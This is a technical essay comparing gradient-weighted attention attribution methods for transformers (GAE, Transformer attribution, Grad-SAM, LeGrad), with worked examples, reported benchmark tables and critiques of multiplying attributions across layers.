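The product on the right is a first-order estimate of what the message from j to i added to the target score. It depends on the value vector's length and direction, which the attention map leaves out. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) likewise criticizes raw attention because the weights don't account for the size of the vectors they multiply.

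Suppose a classifier reads a review that ends in "awful film", followed by [SEP], a token that marks the end of the text. The target score is the logit for "negative". The last layer has two heads, and in both [CLS] attends only to "awful", "film" and [SEP]. In head 1, the gradient at [CLS] is (1, 2), and the value vectors are (2, 1) for "awful", (2, −2) for "film" and (0.1, 0) for [SEP]. The dot products of the gradient with these vectors are 4, −2 and 0.1. The table adds head 2, whose gradients are given rather than calculated.

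| | awful | film | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, attention | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Head 1, gradient | 4 | −2 | 0.1 |
| Head 1, product | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.07 |
| Head 2, attention | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Head 2, gradient | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Head 2, product | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Mean attention | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Sum of products | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.07 |

[SEP] gets 70% of the attention in head 1 and the highest mean attention, but its value vectors are so small or so poorly aligned with the gradient that it adds almost nothing to the score. "Awful" has the lowest mean attention but accounts for nearly all of the score.

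The products in one row add up to gᵢ · oᵢ. In head 1 the output is (0.67, 0), its dot product with (1, 2) is 0.67, and 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.07 is also 0.67. So the method divides the gradient-times-input score of the head's output among the positions that the head read from. In a purely linear network, the products for attention and residual connections also add up to the final output. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, built a toy transformer with three attention layers, residual connections and no nonlinear steps. In each layer, these products added up to the model's output of 0.0955. Real transformers also contain layer normalisation, activation functions and bias terms. Cui and Fan trace the errors of every gradient-weighted method to the assumptions that the network is linear and has no bias.

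The estimate also treats the attention weight as fixed. A word can matter because its key draws attention away from another word, even if its own message is negligible. The product for that layer does not capture this effect, because the gradient with respect to A does not account for how the queries and keys produced A.

### Integrated gradients on attention maps

The product already had a use before anyone turned it into a heatmap. In 2019 Michel, Levy and Neubig ranked attention heads by the absolute value of attention times gradient, averaged over many texts, to decide which heads to remove. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, then scored single connections in BERT, a widely used transformer for classifying text. They replaced the plain gradient with an average, as in integrated gradients:

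$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. At α = 0 no token in the layer attends to any other, and at α = 1 the attention maps have their actual values. Hao and colleagues used 20 steps from 0 to 1, which took about a second for a text of 128 tokens.

One of their examples resembles the invented review. BERT had correctly classified two sentences as contradictory. In the head they plotted, the weights to and from [SEP] were large but their attribution was small, and the largest attributions linked "don't" in the first sentence with "I know" in the second. Hao and colleagues also used the scores to remove heads. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, BERT kept an accuracy of about 60% with a tenth of its heads, against about 40% when they used the 2019 measure to choose the heads. This gap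 does not isolate the benefit of integration, because one measure also takes the largest entry in a head while the other takes an absolute sum. An attack gave stronger evidence that the scores reflect what affects BERT's predictions. They extracted the word patterns with the highest attributions and inserted a single pattern into the first sentence of other pairs. Accuracy on pairs where the first sentence implies the second fell from 82.87% to 0.8%.

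This method scores each connection rather than each input token, and Hao and colleagues used the scores to draw trees of the strongest connections. Cui and Fan also reject using integrated gradients on attention maps, because the maps and the value vectors come from the same features and cannot vary independently. The intermediate points are certainly artificial, since at α = 0.5 every row of the map sums to 0.5, while the rows of a softmax always sum to 1.

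### Transformer attribution

Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf presented Transformer attribution in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. The method computes one score per token for a chosen class. For every attention map A, it uses the gradient ∇A of the class score and the LRP relevance R_A, a matrix of the same shape as A.

The relevance pass starts with 1 on the chosen class and 0 on all others. In a linear layer, input j contributes xⱼwⱼᵢ to output i, and the rule divides the relevance of output i among the inputs whose contributions are not negative. The older positive-only rule required both the input and the weight to be positive. The new rule also counts an input of −0.1 with a weight of −3, which contributes 0.3, so it can handle the negative values that GELU produces.

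Two operations in a transformer combine two sets of activations, and each needs special treatment. One is the residual connection, which adds them. Suppose the two values being added are 101 and −100, and their sum, 1, has a relevance of 1. Dividing that relevance in proportion to the values gives them relevances of 101 and −100. These still total 1, but over many layers the individual relevances can grow very large.

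Attention multiplies weights by values, and the Taylor-based rule doesn't preserve total relevance in this step. If a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 give an output of 2 with relevance 1, the rule gives the weight a relevance of 0.5 × 4 / 2 = 1. The value also gets 1, so the total doubles from 1 to 2. Chefer, Gur and Wolf prove that the rule always doubles the total for a matrix product.

They correct both problems with a normalisation. Let S be the relevance that arrives from above, and let Sᵤ and Sᵥ be the totals that the unnormalised rule gives to the two sides u and v. Then

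$$\bar R^{u}_j = R^{u}_j\;\frac{|S_u|}{|S_u|+|S_v|}\;\frac{S}{S_u}$$

and the same with u and v exchanged. In the residual example, the two sides now get 101/201 ≈ 0.502 and 100/201 ≈ 0.498. In the matrix product, each side gets one half. The totals therefore add up to S again, and neither side can have a negative total or more than S.

This guarantee covers only the totals. If u is (101, −100) and v is (−100, 101), both outputs are 1. If each output has a relevance of 1, each side's relevance also totals 1, so the normalisation changes nothing and the entries of 101 and −100 remain. The normalisation also loses information. In the first example, the side that counted against the output ends up with a positive share almost as large as the other side's.

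Once every map has its gradient and its relevance, the method multiplies the two entry by entry, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads. It then adds the identity matrix for the residual connection and multiplies the layers, as in attention rollout:

$$\bar A^{(l)} = \mathrm{mean}_h\Big(\big(\nabla A^{(l)} \odot R_A^{(l)}\big)^{+}\Big), \qquad C = \big(I+\bar A^{(L)}\big)\cdots\big(I+\bar A^{(1)}\big)$$

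The superscript + sets negative entries to zero. The token scores are the [CLS] row of C, without the entries for special tokens. For a 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches, the row has 196 patch scores. The method arranges them in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarges it to the size of the image.

The product of gradient and relevance is harder to interpret than the product of gradient and attention. In a network where LRP agrees with gradient times input, R_A would equal A ⊙ ∇A. Multiplying by the gradient again would square the gradient, so every entry would be positive, whether or not the message helped. Chefer, Gur and Wolf use different rules, but these can also produce negative relevances, and a negative relevance times a negative gradient passes through the filter as positive evidence.

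### The GAE rule for self-attention

GAE, which the same three researchers introduced in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaces the relevance with the attention map. It starts with R = I and updates R once per layer, from the first to the last:

$$\bar A = \mathrm{mean}_h\big((\nabla A \odot A)^{+}\big), \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

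After the last layer R equals (I + Ā⁽ᴸ⁾)⋯(I + Ā⁽¹⁾), the same product as before, and the scores again come from the [CLS] row. Each entry of Ā is now an average of the message estimates derived above, restricted to the heads where the estimate is positive. (GAE has further rules for models in which one sequence attends to another.)

In the invented review, the [CLS] row of Ā contains 0.55 for "awful", 0.05 for "film" and 0.035 for [SEP]. Suppose the model has one earlier layer, where the only nonzero entry of Ā is 0.4, in the "film" row and the "awful" column. After the first update, the "film" row of R contains 0.4 for "awful" and 1 for "film". After the second update, the [CLS] row of R contains 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.57 for "awful", and the scores for "film" and [SEP] are still 0.05 and 0.035. The extra 0.02 comes from information about "awful" that reached [CLS] through the position of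 "film".

In the last layer of such a classifier, only the [CLS] row of Ā can be nonzero. The prediction depends only on the output at [CLS], so the gradient at every other output is zero.

The example also shows a drawback of removing negative products. Judged by the sum of its products, "film" lowered the score for "negative" by 0.1, whereas [SEP] raised it by 0.07. GAE still ranks "film" above [SEP] because it discards the −0.2 from head 1 before averaging and keeps the 0.1 from head 2. Keeping the sign would avoid this. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* tries both the full gradient and its absolute value as weights.

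GAE is much easier to implement than LRP because it needs only the attention maps and their gradients, whereas LRP requires a custom version of every layer in the network. It is also used well outside language and vision research. Cui and Fan list applications to prostate ultrasound images, gene sequencing data and fake audio detection. GAE does need the attention maps as explicit matrices, which fast attention code often doesn't store. *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (2026), which applies GAE to pictures of rock, replaced the attention modules with an explicit computation and checked that no logit changed by more than 0.0000112.

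### Grad-CAM on attention heads

Both papers use Grad-CAM as a baseline. A transformer has no convolutional feature maps, so someone has to choose a substitute. Chefer, Gur and Wolf considered the final token vectors, but the gradient there is zero for every token except [CLS]. They settled on the last attention layer. Each head's [CLS] row, without [CLS] itself, becomes one feature map, and the average gradient over that row becomes its weight:

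$$\alpha_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{h}_{\mathrm{CLS},j}}, \qquad \mathrm{score}_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h \alpha_h A^{h}_{\mathrm{CLS},j}\Big)$$

For the two heads in the example, the averages are (4 − 2 + 0.1)/3 = 0.7 and (1 + 0.2 + 0)/3 = 0.4. The methods then disagree about the most important token:

| Method | awful | film | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, one weight per head | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
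| GAE, one gradient per entry | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.035 |

Head 1 has a high average gradient because of "awful". Grad-CAM multiplies the head's whole row of attention by that average, and since most of the attention is on [SEP], most of the attribution goes to [SEP] instead of "awful". This weighting treats a head, like a feature map, as useful or harmful as a whole, whereas GAE allows the same head to help at one token and hurt at another.

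In November 2020, *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* made the same correction for convolutional networks. The paper argues that averaging the gradients blurs their effect, so it multiplies each feature map by its gradient at each location before adding the maps.

A poor result for Grad-CAM on a transformer therefore applies only to the adaptation tested. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) count well over 100 plausible adaptations for a single standard image model, which differ in the layer, the kind of activation and the gradients they use. In their example image, intermediate layers often gave more plausible heatmaps than the final layer. Of 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, 101 cited only methods made for convolutional networks, and 26 either justified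 their adaptation or cited work that had made one.

### Results on images

Chefer, Gur and Wolf tested Transformer attribution on ViT-base, an image classifier that treats patches of 16 by 16 pixels as tokens and has almost the same design as BERT. They ran the perturbation tests on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

A second experiment tested how well each heatmap matched the object's outline, using 4,276 ImageNet images in which people had marked the object's pixels. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels correctly labeled as object or background. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) divides the overlap between heatmap and object by the total area they cover. Both require a cut-off, which the experiment set at the heatmap's mean value, but mean average precision (mAP) does not. The table gives all scores as percentages, and the perturbation scores are for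 heatmaps of the predicted class.

| Method | Positive test (low is good) | Negative test (high is good) | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 73.54 | 84.76 | 55.42 |
| Last layer's attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 67.84 | 80.24 | 46.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 64.44 | 71.60 | 40.82 |
| LRP down to the pixels | 41.94 | 43.49 | 51.09 | 55.68 | 32.89 |
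| LRP down to the last attention map | 19.64 | 50.49 | 76.31 | 84.67 | 57.94 |
| Transformer attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 | 79.70 | 86.03 | 61.95 |

Transformer attribution came first in every column. It beat Grad-CAM by a very large margin and attention rollout by a modest one, 3.02 points on the positive test and 1.06 on the negative test. Rollout uses no information about the class, but such information may help little on a dataset with one label per image, since the most conspicuous object is usually the right one. LRP down to the pixels scored almost the same on both tests. Reversing its ranking therefore hardly matters, which means the ranking carries little information about what the classifier used.

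The positive score of Transformer attribution improved from 17.03 to 16.04, and the negative score from 54.16 to 55.04, when the target was the correct class instead of the predicted one. The version of LRP that stops at the last attention map had the same scores for both targets. This suggests that the gradients, rather than the relevances, make the heatmaps specific to a class. Chefer, Gur and Wolf also show that, for images with two objects, only Grad-CAM and their own method produced clearly different heatmaps for the two classes.

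The outline experiment tests plausibility. A classifier might recognise a zebra by its stripes alone, and a faithful heatmap would then leave out the legs and score badly. Chefer, Gur and Wolf acknowledge that it is unclear whether a heatmap should cover the whole object or only the parts that determined the label.

### Film reviews with marked evidence

For text, they used the Movie Reviews part of the ERASER benchmark, in which people marked the passages that justify calling a review positive or negative. They trained BERT-base on 1,600 reviews and tested the attribution methods on 200 others. They compared each method's highest-scoring tokens, from the top 10 to the top 80 in steps of 10, with the marked passages. They measured the match with token F1, which combines the share of chosen tokens that lie in a marked passage with the share of marked tokens that the method found. Transformer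 attribution had the highest F1 throughout this range.

This too measures agreement with people, which can differ from faithfulness to the model. The annotators marked whole sentences, whereas a model may depend on a few words in them. In the heatmaps, the LRP variant that stops at the last attention map highlighted positive and negative words from the same sentence. Chefer, Gur and Wolf say this inability to separate the classes helped its score, because the annotators had marked all those words together. Grad-CAM often highlighted evidence for the opposite class. Rollout put most of its weight on [SEP], which is consistent with the method ignoring the value vectors. Transformer attribution counted the two halves of "joyless" as evidence for opposite classes, which looks odd but follows from BERT's vocabulary splitting the word into "joy" and "less".

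### How much each component adds

Chefer, Gur and Wolf also ran reduced versions of Transformer attribution on the image tests:

| Version | Positive test | Negative test | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| Attention in place of the gradient | 18.23 | 52.88 | 59.88 |
| Last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 59.93 |
| One layer near the input only | 27.33 | 37.42 | 39.06 |

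On the positive test, the version that uses only the last layer scores within a point of the full method, which takes the product across all twelve layers. Chefer, Gur and Wolf conclude that most of the advantage comes from combining relevance with gradients, since their last-layer version beats the other methods that use only that layer.

The negative test supports this conclusion less strongly. Without the other layers, the score drops by 1.73 points to 52.43, below attention rollout at 53.10. Combining the layers puts Transformer attribution ahead of rollout on this test. Replacing the gradient with attention worsens the score by only 1.2 points on the positive test and 1.28 on the negative one, so the gradient's share of the improvement is also small on ImageNet. The layer near the input does far worse than the last one, probably because most of the information [CLS] uses reaches it in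 later layers.

How the layers are combined can still matter a great deal. The supplement to *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* replaces the update R ← R + ĀR with R ← ĀR and tests the change on LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images, by removing words from the question. The positive score, where the highest-ranked words are removed first, rose from 21.61 to 41.72. The negative score, where the lowest-ranked words are removed first, fell from 48.70 to 41.72. Because the two scores were equal, the ranking no longer distinguished important words from unimportant ones. Without the running sum, a token gets credit only for information that passes through attention in every layer, and information that travels along a residual connection is not counted.

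*Grad-SAM* (Barkan, Hauon and colleagues, 2021) also multiplies BERT's attention maps by their positive gradients, but it retains contributions from all layers by averaging the results over heads and layers instead of taking a product across layers. Cui and Fan argue that multiplying gradient-weighted maps together has no sound interpretation.

### Whether LRP is necessary

In models that use only self-attention, GAE and Transformer attribution differ in just one factor, so comparing them shows what LRP contributes. Chefer, Gur and Wolf compared them on ViT-base and on VisualBERT, which puts the words of a question and the regions of an image into one sequence. For LXMERT, which also has cross-attention, they ran GAE with and without LRP. In the VisualBERT and LXMERT experiments, they used 10,000 questions and removed either image regions or words, leaving the other input intact.

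| Model, input removed | Positive, with LRP | Positive, without | Negative, with LRP | Negative, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-base, image | 17.03 | 17.32 | 54.16 | 54.61 |
| VisualBERT, image | 49.39 | 49.90 | 68.19 | 68.40 |
| VisualBERT, text | 33.91 | 31.66 | 49.68 | 52.79 |
| LXMERT, image | 51.10 | 51.10 | 62.41 | 63.24 |
| LXMERT, text | 21.68 | 21.61 | 48.25 | 48.70 |

Low positive and high negative scores are again better. Leaving LRP out improved the negative score in all five comparisons. The positive score was slightly better with LRP in two comparisons, better without it in two and tied in one. The only differences above a point are for VisualBERT's text, and both favour GAE. Chefer, Gur and Wolf conclude that LRP is unnecessary, and in the supplement they advise dropping it because it is so laborious to implement.

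The conclusion is well supported for the formula they tested. Replacing R_A with A saves a great deal of work, worsens results by less than a point on each of these perturbation tests, and leaves a product with a clear first-order meaning. But the comparison doesn't show that relevance propagation is useless for transformers, because Transformer attribution uses LRP only to weight the attention maps, which it then combines by rollout. It doesn't test a method that carries relevance all the way to the input with rules suited to attention. The full LRP baseline did badly on ViT-base, but it used rules designed for other networks.

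The choice of models also limits how far these results apply. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, ViT-base closely resembles it, and VisualBERT and LXMERT both date from 2019. All four read their whole input at once and choose a single label or answer. Neither paper tested the scores on a model that generates text. In such a model, each new token has its own target score, and the causal mask favours the earliest positions.

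## What the product over layers computes, and changes made to it since 2021

GAE combines its gradient-weighted maps by multiplying one factor per layer. For three layers, multiplying out the brackets gives

$$(I+\bar A_3)(I+\bar A_2)(I+\bar A_1) = I + (\bar A_1+\bar A_2+\bar A_3) + (\bar A_3\bar A_2+\bar A_3\bar A_1+\bar A_2\bar A_1) + \bar A_3\bar A_2\bar A_1$$

In the [CLS] row, the identity matrix affects only the score of [CLS] itself. The sum Ā₁ + Ā₂ + Ā₃ credits each position with what [CLS] reads directly from it in each layer. The remaining terms multiply maps from different layers and cover indirect routes. For example, the entry for token j in Ā₃Ā₁ adds up the routes in which some position k reads from j in layer 1 and [CLS] reads from k in layer 3. With 12 layers, there are 12 single-layer terms and 4,083 cross-layer products.

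Only the products of maps from different layers track how tokens mix. When information about "awful" moves to the position of "film" and [CLS] then gets it from that position, the single-layer terms credit "film" instead of "awful". Attention rollout multiplies the maps to correct this error, and GAE adopted the multiplication from it.

### Whether contributions can be multiplied

In their September 2026 preprint, Cui and Fan object to the multiplication because of what the entries mean. Attention weights are proportions, so their products are also proportions, but a gradient-weighted entry is already an amount of the target score. If a model predicts a length in metres, each entry is in metres, a product of two entries is in square metres and a product of three is in cubic metres, and GAE adds all of these together.

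The problem also shows up without considering units. The gradient in an early layer already reflects everything the network does afterwards, so multiplying by a later layer's entry counts that layer twice. Suppose a message from token 3 to position 2 in layer 1 adds 0.06 to the target score, entirely because [CLS] attends to position 2 in layer 3. The entry in Ā₁ is then 0.06, which is the message's full effect. If the entry for position 2 in the [CLS] row of Ā₃ is 0.2, GAE multiplies the two and assigns token 3 only 0.012.

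Cui and Fan explain that the method still works because the entries in each map are small. ViT-base spreads a probability below 1, or a logit usually below 20, over 197 × 197 entries per map. Products of these entries are smaller still, so the single-layer terms determine the scores. On 5,000 ImageNet images, the 2.3 billion entries of Ā had a mean of about 0.00002. Only 0.2% reached 0.001, and only four entries reached 1.

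The mean alone is weak evidence because the values are unevenly spread. A map has 38,809 entries, so the mean total per map is about 0.82. In the last layer only the [CLS] row can be nonzero, so that layer's entire total lies in that row. A perturbation test provides better evidence. Cui and Fan removed tokens in GAE's order and in the order given by a plain sum over layers, and the two sets of curves were nearly identical.

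On ViT-base, then, GAE does very little of the tracing that multiplying the layers was meant to provide. It mostly sums the direct gradient-weighted attention from [CLS] to each position across layers. This fits the ablation in GAE's supplement, where keeping only the product of all layers made the ranking useless.

The preprint does not show that this holds for other models. It reports the sizes of the entries for LXMERT and for DETR, a transformer that detects objects in images, but gives no perturbation curves for either. The mean entry size for LXMERT was about nine times that for ViT-base, and 1,025 of DETR's 26.5 billion entries reached 1. The experiments include no text generators. The preprint also does not establish that the plain sum is more faithful than GAE. Cui and Fan consider perturbation tests flawed and use them only to show that the two rankings are close.

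### Dependence on the scale of the output

If the products are not negligible, GAE's ranking depends on the units of the target score. Multiplying the target score by a constant c multiplies every gradient by c, and the product becomes

$$I + c\sum_l \bar A_l + c^2\sum_{k>l}\bar A_k\bar A_l + c^3\,\bar A_3\bar A_2\bar A_1$$

Suppose token a scores 0.05 from the single-layer terms and 0 from the products, while token b scores 0.04 from the single-layer terms and 0.001 from the products. Token a ranks higher, at 0.05 to 0.041. With c = 20, the single-layer terms grow by a factor of 20 and the products by a factor of 400, so token a scores 1.0 and token b scores 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. Token b now ranks higher, although nothing about the model's decision has changed.

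Cui and Fan demonstrate the effect with their toy transformer, which has a [CLS] position and two patches. Its output is the sum of the two numbers in the final [CLS] vector. The [CLS] vector starts at zero, so the entire output of 0.0955 comes from the patches. When they multiply the inputs by 10,000, the output rises to 955 and the cross-layer products become much larger than the single-layer terms.

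The toy network is linear, so the patches' exact contributions are easy to calculate. They are 0.0439 and 0.0516, which makes the second patch's share 54% at every scale. The table compares this with the shares calculated from the toy model's matrices, including those at two intermediate scales.

| Second patch's share of the patch scores | Output 0.0955 | Output 1 | Output 10 | Output 955 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
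| Exact contribution | 54% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Sum over layers | 51% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| GAE's product over layers | 51% | 52% | 58% | 64% |

An output of 10 is ordinary for a logit, but the toy example exaggerates the effect because each map divides the output among only nine entries. In the table, the plain sum is stable but misses the exact share by three points, because it credits positions instead of the tokens whose information they hold.

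### Normalisation and the residual path

Dividing the target score by its own value fixes the output at 1. The choice of units, such as metres or centimetres, then no longer matters, but the double counting remains.

Normalising each row of the maps makes entry (i, j) the share of position i's contribution that came from position j. These shares can be multiplied. If [CLS] got 20% of its contribution from position 2, and position 2 got 30% of its own from token 3, then 6% of [CLS]'s contribution came from token 3 by that route.

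Whether normalising gives the right answer depends on how the residual connection is treated. GAE adds an unweighted identity matrix for it. In the toy model, normalising only the attention part and then adding the identity gives the second patch 56% at every scale, which removes the dependence on scale but leaves an error. If the residual connection also gets its gradient-weighted contribution before the rows are normalised, the product gives the second patch exactly 54%, the correct share. In the last layer, [CLS] then gets 60% from its own position, 23% from the first patch's position and 17% from the second's, and the two earlier layers divide these amounts further.

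In a linear network, this is the basic rule of LRP, and it is just as unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Normalisation can therefore resolve the objection about units, but it requires a different method from GAE.

An earlier proposal had already moved in this direction. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, normalise each row of Ā and replace GAE's update with a weighted average:

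$$R \leftarrow \alpha R + (1-\alpha)\bar A R, \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{avg}\!\left(\frac{(\nabla Y\odot Y)^+}{(\nabla Y\odot Y)^+ + (\nabla Y'\odot Y')^+}\right)$$

Y contains the token vectors that enter the attention step, and Y′ contains the vectors that the step produces. Each gradient is that of the target score. If gradient times input is 3 for every number in Y and 1 for every number in Y′, then α, the weight on the old relevance, is 0.75.

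The formula averages over the whole layer, so a position that took in a lot of new information gets the same α as one that took in none. The gradient at Y also includes both paths out of Y, the residual connection and attention, which biases α towards the residual path. Huang and colleagues report that their method gets better perturbation results than existing methods on visual question answering and image captioning. They tested it on CLIPmapper, a model they built for the purpose.

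### Adding the layers instead

Grad-SAM avoids the product altogether. Barkan and colleagues score token j by averaging the positive products over all L layers, H heads and n rows:

$$\mathrm{score}_j = \frac{1}{LHn}\sum_{l,h,i} A^{l,h}_{ij}\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{l,h}_{ij}}\right)^{+}$$

Every term is in units of the target score, so rescaling the output cannot change the ranking. Unlike the single-layer terms of GAE, the sum includes what every position read from token j, not just what [CLS] read, so it counts information passed between two ordinary tokens. But information that passes through several positions is counted again at each step, and each step credits the position being read from.

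Barkan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on four datasets and masked the 20% of tokens with the highest scores. The table gives the resulting loss of accuracy in percentage points, so higher is better. AG News is a set of articles sorted by topic, and the task in MultiRC is to decide whether an answer to a question about a text is correct.

| Score | SST | AG News | IMDb | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
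| Attention | 11.3 | 11.8 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Full gradient | 7.2 | 10.9 | 3.1 | 11.3 |
| Positive gradient | 17.9 | 13.2 | 5.9 | 12.0 |
| Attention × full gradient | 15.2 | 12.0 | 5.2 | 10.3 |
| Attention × positive gradient (Grad-SAM) | 19.5 | 14.0 | 6.5 | 12.2 |
| Attention paid by [CLS] | 16.5 | 17.7 | 5.5 | 8.2 |

Grad-SAM performs best on three datasets but clearly worse than the attention of [CLS] on AG News. Most of its lead over attention comes from the positive gradients, and multiplying them by the attention weights adds 0.2 to 1.6 points. The experiment did not include GAE, so it doesn't show whether adding the layers works better than multiplying them.

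If the attention weights add so little, one could leave them out. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, do this for image models. For each layer l they average the token vectors that the layer outputs, apply the model's final classifier to the average and take the score sˡ for the chosen class. The heatmap uses the gradients of these scores:

$$\mathrm{score}_j = \frac{1}{L}\sum_l \frac{1}{H(n+1)}\sum_{h,i}\left(\frac{\partial s^l}{\partial A^{l,h}_{ij}}\right)^{+}$$

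where n is the number of patches. Each layer has its own target score, so the gradient for layer l does not pass through any later layer. The score measures how much token j would help if a position attended to it more, whether or not the position attended to it much in the first place. Bousselham and colleagues see an advantage in this, because vision transformers often direct a lot of attention to a few background patches and methods that multiply by attention then highlight them.

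They compared LeGrad with GAE on an ImageNet classifier and on four sizes of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. These are their perturbation results for the predicted class:

| Model | Positive test, GAE | Positive test, LeGrad | Negative test, GAE | Negative test, LeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 17.30 | 15.20 | 54.68 | 54.72 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 18.66 | 15.06 | 47.91 | 50.24 |
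| ViT-L/14, CLIP | 20.67 | 15.98 | 49.69 | 53.11 |
| ViT-H/14, CLIP | 26.17 | 19.30 | 56.55 | 60.02 |
| ViT-bigG/14, CLIP | 29.21 | 21.33 | 57.95 | 62.62 |

Lower scores are better on the positive test, and higher scores are better on the negative one. LeGrad does better throughout, though by only 0.04 points on the ImageNet classifier's negative test, and its lead grows with the size of the CLIP model. It is also faster, processing 96 images per second compared with 21. TextSpan, a method for CLIP that uses no gradients, does about as well as LeGrad on these tests.

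The differences look much larger in tests of finding objects. On OpenImages, which has thousands of object classes, LeGrad's overlap with the marked objects was 48.38% with the smallest CLIP model, against 5.87% for GAE. But the test rescales each heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and counts only values above 0.5 as the object. If one background patch has a very high score, everything else falls below the cut-off. On ImageNet images with marked outlines, LeGrad led by 11.2 points on mIoU, which used this cut-off, and by 4.2 points on mAP, which doesn't need a cut-off.

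LeGrad's lead over GAE also can't be attributed to adding layers alone. When Bousselham and colleagues kept only positive gradients on the ViT-L/14 model, giving each layer its own target score raised the negative test result from 49.32 to 54.48, a larger difference than LeGrad's whole lead. The smallest CLIP model did best on the negative test with only the last few layers, while larger models needed more.

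Cui and Fan propose their own sum over layers, called Cumulative Asset Holdings. They apply integrated gradients to the token vectors entering each attention layer and add up the scores at each position:

$$\mathrm{CAH}_i = \sum_l \mathrm{IG}^{(l)}_i$$

The name comes from an analogy with a group of people who trade a fixed sum of money until one of them, [CLS], holds all of it. A patch's score is the total of its holdings over time. Cui and Fan judge the method only by how closely the integrated gradients in each layer add up to the output, which doesn't guarantee that the output is divided correctly among the patches. In their toy model, the method gives the second patch 50%, which is further from the exact 54% than the plain sum of GAE's maps is. The method credits a position for holding information a long time, even if the information came from somewhere else.

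### Integrating along the attention map

Every method that uses the gradient at a single point can miss an effect that has saturated. If the target score stops rising once an attention weight exceeds 0.25, and the actual weight is 0.5, the gradient is zero and GAE assigns the connection no relevance. Self-attention attribution, the method of Hao and colleagues, still credits the connection, because its integral includes the smaller weights at which the score rises.

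Cui and Fan's objection that attention maps and value vectors cannot vary independently overstates the problem, since one can hold the value vectors fixed, scale the map, and run the rest of the network from there. F(αA) is well defined at every step, and the attributions in a layer sum to F(A) − F(0), the difference that the layer's attention makes. The objection is sound if one wants scores for the input tokens, because changing a token would change both the weights and the values. Hao and colleagues instead score the connections, given the values that the layer computed.

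The baseline is a more serious weakness. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) points out that integrated gradients assume a neutral reference state, but in a standard transformer other heads and the residual connections usually remain active. Suppose the target score is 5 with a layer's attention and 3 without it. The attributions for that layer add up to only 2, and the remaining 3 could still depend on particular words through earlier layers and the residual path.

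The experiments suggest that the scores are still informative. Hao and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy collapsed when they removed the two heads with the highest attribution from every layer, but that the model still performed well with only those two heads in each layer. Ranking heads by their average attention separated important heads from unimportant ones less clearly. The important heads were similar across datasets with similar tasks, such as MNLI and another set of sentence pairs, but different for film reviews. These tests concern heads, so they provide little evidence about the scores of individual words.

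To follow information across layers, Hao and colleagues add attributions instead of multiplying them. They look for a tree of connections that maximises

$$\sum_l \sum_{(i,j)\in E^l} a^l_{ij} \;-\; \lambda \sum_l |E^l|$$

where aˡᵢⱼ is the attribution of a connection in layer l, summed over heads, Eˡ is the set of connections kept in that layer and λ penalises large trees. A step-by-step search builds the tree from the top layer down and, below the last layer, considers only connections with more than 0.4 times the layer's highest attribution. For one positive film review, the tree gathers information from the start of the sentence at "has" and from the end at "spirit", then joins the two at "matched". It traces mixing without multiplying contributions, but it produces a diagram instead of one score per token.

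### Negative and absolute gradients

GAE, Grad-SAM and LeGrad all discard negative gradients. Barkan and colleagues explain that many attention weights in BERT are close to zero but have negative gradients, and their sum can cancel the few large positive entries. Keeping the negative gradients lowered their results on every dataset, which supports this explanation. LeGrad's results for ViT-L/14 also got worse when negative gradients were kept.

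*Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers and a colleague, argues for keeping the sign. It replaces the positive gradient in GAE with one of two alternatives:

$$\bar A = \mathrm{mean}_h(\nabla A \odot A) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \bar A = \mathrm{mean}_h(|\nabla A| \odot A)$$

The absolute version highlights everything the model has learned to recognise and ignores the background, but it cannot distinguish between classes. The full version gives negative scores to a competing class in the same image, which is why it outperforms GAE on the negative test with the zebra. In that test, which used 5,000 combined images, the model at first recognised the original object more often as tokens were removed.

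On images with a single object, the full version does poorly. In an image of a snail, it mainly highlights the area where the head meets the shell. The paper suggests that all 1,000 classes draw on the same region in such an image, so the gradient shows what distinguishes a snail from similar animals rather than the whole snail. Using the difference between two classes' logits as the target makes the comparison explicit. Positive scores then mark evidence for one class, and negative scores mark evidence for the other.

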